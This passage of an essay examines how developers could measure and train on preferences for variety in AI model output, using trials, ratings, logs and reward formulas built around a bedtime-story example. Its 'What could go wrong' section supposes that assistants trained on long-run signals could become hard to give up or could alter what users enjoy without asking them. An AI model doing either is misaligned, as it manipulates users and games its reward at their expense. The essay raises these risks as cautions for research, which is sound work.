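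A developer could choose a score that produces the right number of goblins for her. If she reads 300 replies a month, the best number is about ten, which a bonus of 0.58 points would produce on average. But no rater would arrive at 0.58 by judging one reply, because the figure depends on $\beta$, on how common goblins were before training and on how many replies she reads. With the same bonus, someone who reads 30 replies a month would see one goblin on average, and someone who reads 3,000 would see a hundred.

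## What data could capture preferences over time and across people

Learning how many goblins one reader wants requires data that link one response to another. Developers could vary what people see before they judge a response, wait longer before asking for their judgment, or compare people who saw different amounts of repetition.

| Design | What it can identify | Main bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
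| History-conditioned comparison | How earlier responses change the choice of the next one | Outside raters have to imagine someone else's boredom | Cheap per answer, but may expose past conversations |
| Set comparison | Whether one whole series is better than another | Reading a series in one sitting exaggerates the need for variety | Far more reading per answer |
| Repeated ratings | How one person's enjoyment changes | Bored people drop out, and standards drift | Weeks of payments and a lasting record of each person |
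| Delayed ratings | What people think of a response after using it | Hindsight and poor memory | Days of waiting and some record of later activity |
| Randomized trial | How much repetition itself changes enjoyment | People act differently when they know researchers are watching | Hundreds or thousands of people for weeks |
| Usage logs | What people ask for and return to | Choices mix liking with habit and with what was on offer | Cheap for the company, but very private |
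| Sample of output | How alike the responses to many people are | The answer depends on the measure of likeness | Cheap, but someone still has to judge the result |

### The next response or the whole series

The simplest change is to ask Ruth, the evening after she hears a detective story, whether she wants another detective story or a ghost story. She can answer with one click, and her answer draws on having heard the first story. A developer who wants millions of answers may prefer to pay outside raters to read a summary of Ruth's week and choose for her. But people are bad at predicting their own boredom, and there is little reason to expect them to predict a stranger's any better. Using raters also raises a privacy concern, because they would be reading Ruth's conversations.

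The record needs dates, whoever answers. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who shows signs of a mental health problem ten times. In one conversation this may just be curiosity, but across ten weekly conversations it may point to something serious, even though the amount of text is similar. For boredom, the shorter interval is worse, since ten stories with storms are more tiresome in one evening than over ten weeks. Mitchell and colleagues add that language models often reason badly about time even when they have the exact dates. So a reward model would probably work better if a separate program calculated the time since each story.

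Comparing sets of stories takes much more work than comparing single stories. If a story takes five minutes to read, comparing two stories takes ten minutes, and comparing two series of nightly stories, each two weeks long, takes well over two hours. Either comparison produces only one answer, though an answer about two series covers everything about them, including the order of the stories. But people who choose whole sets tend to pick more variety than they go on to enjoy. A developer could reduce this bias by sending someone one series, a story a night for two weeks, then the other series in the same way, and only then asking which was better. Each answer would take a month, and memory might still favour the varied series, so it would help to collect nightly ratings too and see where they disagree with the final answer.

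### Asking again later

Repeated ratings show how one person's enjoyment changes from week to week, but not why. A fall could come from boredom, stricter standards or a bad month at work.

It is also hard to know how long to keep asking people for ratings. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction*, a review of research on robots and virtual characters, adopts the definition that long-term interaction begins when the novelty effect wears off. The review found only four papers that explicitly studied long-term engagement. In one, 23 children had three ten-minute sessions with a robot over ten days, which may not have been long enough for the novelty to fade. A study of an assistant should probably continue until ratings have been stable for several weeks.

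A delayed rating is a person's judgment of one response after they have had a chance to use it. BITE, a browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested on eight people for two weeks, collects such ratings. It detects conversations on nine topics, such as shopping, travel and homework, and asks the user for an initial rating. If the user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE asks for another. The 71 follow-up ratings came an average of 44 hours after the first ones.

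Participants changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it 32 times and raising it 8 times (p = 0.045). A 32-to-8 split would be much stronger evidence if every rating had come from a different person, so the modest p-value presumably reflects how few people took part. Trust was one of five qualities tested, and ratings of the other four did not change reliably.

These ratings measure how advice turned out, not whether people get tired of repetition. BITE's topics don't include creative writing, so Ruth's bedtime stories would never trigger a question. A developer could keep most of the software and change the trigger. For example, the software could ask after the tenth story of the month whether the user would have liked something different.

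BITE also shows some of the difficulties of collecting such data. Each participant earned $40 to $100 and filled in a daily diary. Their browsing history stayed on their computers unless they agreed to share the part between a conversation and the related email, and three participants wanted finer control than that. The repeated surveys may also have changed participants' answers, as one said the surveys had made them more aware of how readily the AI model affirmed them.

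### A trial that varies repetition

To learn how repetition affects people, researchers have to control who experiences it. *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, a review, describes a randomized trial in which Bickmore and colleagues tested making a conversational program less repetitive and having it tell stories. These changes kept people more engaged over the long term but had a negative effect on their behaviour. *Promoting Physical Activity Through Conversational Agents*, another review, instead recommends more varied content because participants in many exercise programs said the novelty wore off. Both findings can be true, so a trial should measure whether people enjoy an assistant and whether it does its job.

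Suppose 400 people who already get a bedtime story every evening join a six-week trial. Half, chosen at random, get a repetitive assistant that tells detective stories from Monday to Saturday for four weeks. The others get a varied assistant that tells six other kinds of story. For the last two weeks, everyone gets the varied assistant.

On the Sunday before the trial and every Sunday during it, both groups get the same new detective story and rate their enjoyment from 0 to 100. Since the story is the same, its quality can't explain a difference between the groups. Participants also choose between a detective story and a ghost story for an extra reading, and say how much they would miss the service, which keeps wanting separate from liking. The average enjoyment ratings might look like this:

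| Sunday | Varied group | Repetitive group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Week 1 | 79 | 71 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 78 | 66 | 12 |
| Week 3 | 77 | 63 | 14 |
| Week 4 | 76 | 61 | 15 |
| Week 5 (both varied) | 75 | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| Week 6 (both varied) | 74 | 70.25 | 3.75 |

Enjoyment in the repetitive group falls by 19 points in four weeks. But it falls by 4 points in the varied group too, perhaps because the whole service has become less exciting, so only 15 points come from the repetition. A statistical model of person $i$'s rating in week $t$ separates the two:

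$$\text{rating}_{it}=a+w_t+g_t R_i+\text{error}.$$

Here $a$ is the average at the start, $w_t$ is the change that affects everyone, and $R_i$ is 1 for people in the repetitive group and 0 for the rest. The interaction between group and week, $g_t$, estimates the effect of repetition. It is −8 after one week and −15 after four.

The satiation model of Liu and colleagues turns these gaps into two numbers that an assistant can use. If $D_t$ is the size of the gap, $\lambda$ is the strength of satiation and $\gamma$ is the share that lasts from one week to the next, then

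$$D_{t+1}=\gamma\,(D_t+\lambda)$$

during the repetitive weeks, and $D_{t+1}=\gamma D_t$ afterwards. Each gap in the first four weeks is half the previous gap plus 8, so $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 16. The last two weeks check this result, because the gap should then halve each week, as it does here. If it had stayed at 15, the model would be wrong about recovery.

A trial of this size could easily show that people get bored, but not how fast they recover. Suppose the change in people's ratings since the start has a standard deviation of 20 points. Each gap then has a standard error of 2, so a gap of 15 is very unlikely to be chance. But if the errors in different weeks are independent, the drop from 15 to 7.5 would narrow $\gamma$ only to between about 0.2 and 0.8. With 4,000 people, the range would be about 0.4 to 0.6. At BITE's rates of pay, six weeks would cost between 48,000 and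 120,000 dollars for 400 people, and ten times as much for 4,000.

### From the trial to a reward

The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ can now include the user's history $h$:

$$r(x,y,h)=r_0(x,y)-c\,\lambda\,s_k,\qquad s_k\leftarrow\gamma\,(s_k+u_k).$$

The score for a fresh story is $r_0$. The stock of satiation with stories of kind $k$ is $s_k$, which the assistant updates once a week. Each story of that kind during the week adds one sixth to $u_k$, so six stories make it 1. The number $c$ converts rating points into reward points, and we can estimate it from the Sunday choices. If people enjoy one story 10 points more than another and choose it about 73 per cent of the time, 10 rating points equal 1 reward point and $c$ is 0.1.

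After three weeks of detective stories, $s_k$ is 0.875, and the next detective story loses 1.4 points. If it would normally lead a ghost story by 1 point, it now trails by 0.4, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the ghost story about 60 per cent of the time. After a week of various other stories, the loss shrinks to 0.7 points and the detective story leads again. An assistant that uses this reward would bring detective stories back without anyone writing a rule for when to do so. It would still have to plan ahead when choosing a slightly worse story tonight makes later stories better.

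All of this uses an average across people. Ruth's $\lambda$ might be 30 and Sam's zero, and seven noisy Sunday ratings are too few to estimate either one well. The assistant could start everyone at the average and adjust as their own ratings come in. A micro-randomized trial, which repeatedly randomizes what each person gets, would help because it provides many comparisons per person. *Promoting Physical Activity Through Conversational Agents* reports that researchers are using such trials to develop conversational agents that adapt their support to the moment. With stories, though, what someone got last night affects how much they enjoy tonight's story, so the analysis has to account for this carryover.

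Mitchell and colleagues list some general weaknesses of controlled trials of this kind: people drop out, volunteers may be unusual, and most trials last only weeks. Dropout would be a particular problem here, because it would probably be highest in the repetitive group and make repetition look less harmful than it is.

### What people's messages reveal

Users already give developers a lot of feedback without being asked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27 per cent of messages, the user tried again and gave feedback. In 5 per cent they tried again without giving any, and only 1.25 per cent contained praise.

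A user who writes "not another storm, please" is expressing a preference that depends on earlier stories, without having been asked for it. But if Ruth gets a detective story on Monday and opens a new conversation on Tuesday to ask for a ghost story, the system of Jin and colleagues would count her message as an initial request, not as feedback that she wants a change.

Jin and colleagues also use each person's conversations to write a short description of their tastes, which a reward model uses when scoring responses. This helps with lasting preferences, such as a liking for statistics. But recording that Ruth loves detective stories could lead the assistant to tell her even more of them. The description would also have to include how many she has had lately to help prevent boredom.

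*UPSHIFT* (2026) proposes a method that learns from a user's follow-up messages how to steer a model's responses towards their tastes. The paper acknowledges that a follow-up may not lead to a better answer, since the model can misunderstand the feedback, the task may have moved on, or the user may have changed goals. The method therefore combines many messages and keeps what they have in common. That could work badly for a preference for variety. If Ruth asks for ghosts after detectives and for detectives after ghosts, her requests point in opposite directions and may cancel out.

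Logs also raise the most serious privacy concerns, because companies hold most of them and people may write things in a conversation that they never expected a researcher to read. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly during a study instead of once at the start. They also discuss using language models to simulate users over long periods, which avoids exposing real people. Simulated users could help test software, but they would be poor evidence about boredom, because their training or instructions determine how quickly they appear bored.

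### Judging a whole collection

None of these designs shows whether too many people are getting the same story. A developer can measure the overlap with a small sample of responses given to different people. For example, 200 randomly chosen ghost stories are enough to estimate the share that open with a storm to within about seven percentage points. Generating the stories from standard prompts avoids reading anyone's conversations, but it may exaggerate the sameness because real users add their own details.

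If 60 per cent of the stories open with a storm, someone still has to decide whether that is too many. The developer could give judges two collections of 30 stories whose individual ratings are equally good and ask which collection they would want a country's children to grow up with. Judges who read 30 ghost stories in a row will be tired of storms, although each child hears only one story that night. It might therefore be better to describe each collection's mix and show only a few stories in full.

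Measuring the effects of sameness requires randomizing groups rather than individuals, because giving one student an unusual essay topic barely changes the class as a whole. Researchers could take 40 writing classes of 30 students and randomly give half the classes an assistant that varies its suggestions from student to student. The trial would involve 1,200 students but only 40 classes to compare, so it could detect only large effects.

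Who should judge a collection depends on whom it affects. An editor can judge an anthology, and a teacher can judge a set of essays. For stories or political arguments that reach a whole country, a randomly selected panel would be fairer than the company, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The panel would need enough people with uncommon tastes and views, because a majority vote could approve a collection that leaves those tastes and views out.

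Such a panel might also decide that there was too much variety. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI for well-being, argues that heavy personalization can weaken what people have in common. It cites a theory that people want both to be different from others and to belong. If every child heard different bedtime stories, for example, children would have fewer shared stories to talk about at school.

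### Whether developers can just ask

A developer might avoid most of this by asking people how much variety they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people say they value with what they rate highly. It used PRISM, a public dataset in which people stated how much they cared about qualities such as creativity, factual accuracy and safety, then rated answers from several AI models to the same prompt. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

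People who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that other participants had found strong on it. But on average they did not give extra weight to the text feature the researchers used to measure that quality, such as varied vocabulary for creativity. The researchers may have chosen poor measures, since most of the features had little to do with how people perceived the responses. The ratings also depended heavily on things the survey hadn't asked about, especially response length.

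Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less credit for length. This suggests asking specific questions such as "How soon would you want another detective story?" instead of "How important is variety to you?"

But even specific requests barely improved predictions. A model that ignored all personal information put pairs of responses in the right order 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding personal information of any kind raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues did find lasting differences in how much weight people gave to length and some other features, but personal information added little because the typical person had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's own weights well. They also describe a follow-up with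 530 of the same people two years later, in which training on a person's own choices helped only slightly more than training on everyone's.

PRISM can't show how well people know how much variety they want, because its survey didn't ask about repetition and participants stated their priorities only once. It does suggest that developers should check what people say they want against their later choices, which is possible for sequential variety but much harder for population variety. A person's choice of a bedtime story doesn't show whether they would mind a million others getting the same one, so developers have to ask, even if the answers are unreliable.

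### The case for training on the long run

Developers could use such data only to test assistants, or also to train them. Denton and colleagues argue for training on signals that cover days, months and years, partly because of the history of recommender systems. Platforms originally designed these systems to increase clicks, views and likes. When they saw that such signals often diverged from what users wanted in the longer term, many turned to measures such as retention, the share of users who stay. Denton and colleagues think retention was still a poor measure of people's well-being, and that AI models that help people think, write and manage their relationships need a better one.

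Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after weeks of it the user may still be avoiding the truth. They describe three training signals, from cheapest to most expensive, and each has a counterpart for repetition:

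| Signal | Example for bedtime stories |
|---|---|
| A feature of one reply that predicts later benefit | The plot differs from those this user heard last week |
| A model that predicts the eventual outcome from a partial record | After six stories, it estimates how much the user will have enjoyed the month |
| A comparison of complete histories | People choose between two months of stories |

The easy-to-collect signal works only if researchers have shown that it predicts what people care about later, so somebody has to collect the harder-to-get data first. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to build long-term preference datasets and use measures of change in training. All three papers are mainly about harms such as dependence and loss of skill, so their arguments apply only partly to boredom, where mistakes are usually less serious and easier to reverse.

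### What could go wrong

The easiest long-term measure for companies to collect is whether people come back, but this may track wanting more than liking. An assistant trained to increase visits could succeed by becoming hard to give up. Anderson and colleagues point out that people are sometimes better off using the assistant less.

More worryingly, training on a whole year rewards an assistant for changing what people enjoy. In the long run, Ruth gets 9 points a night from alternating stories. If the assistant could stop her from minding repetition, she would get 10 a night from detective stories alone. That would have the same effect as the pill that cures her boredom, but without asking her. An assistant trained on separate episodes can also change people's tastes, but its training doesn't reward it for the effect on later ratings. Such changes are plausible, since a month of using ChatGPT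 has already changed whom some people would choose to talk to about personal issues. One safeguard is to judge each plan by the tastes people had at the start, but that would also penalize an assistant that taught someone to love poetry.

Long delays also make it hard to tell which response affected a rating. Suppose someone reads 300 replies in a month and rates the month as a whole. If the rating is the sum of 300 independent effects of similar size, detecting the effect of one reply takes about 300 times as many ratings as judging that reply directly. But a habit such as the goblins appears in many replies, so its effects add up over the month and become easier to detect. Monthly ratings are therefore much better for finding bad habits than bad replies. Even then, Denton and colleagues note, people's lives contain many other influences, and the evidence usually arrives after the model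 is finished. By the time a year-long study ends, people may have stopped using the assistant it describes.

Developers also have to consider whether the data are worth collecting. Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term measurement is noisy and sensitive, but reply that follow-ups can be optional and collect very little. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that people should choose the mode themselves and be able to overrule it. They admit this doesn't completely solve the problem, because defaults and labels influence what people choose.

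The simplest alternative is to let users ask for something different. Ruth can ask for a ghost story tonight, or tell the assistant once never to repeat the previous night's kind of story, and no one has to train a model on her history. The WildChat messages show that people often ask for changes. But asking works only if the model can still produce something else, and if the user notices the repetition and knows what else to ask for. Asking also can't produce variety across a population, since no user sees what the others receive.

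Researchers could test this alternative by adding a third group to the trial, whose members would get detective stories by default and a button marked "something different tonight". If the button closed most of the 15-point gap, training on months of personal data to fix Ruth's bedtime stories would be hard to justify. If people rarely pressed it and still enjoyed the stories less each week, the case for such training would be much stronger.
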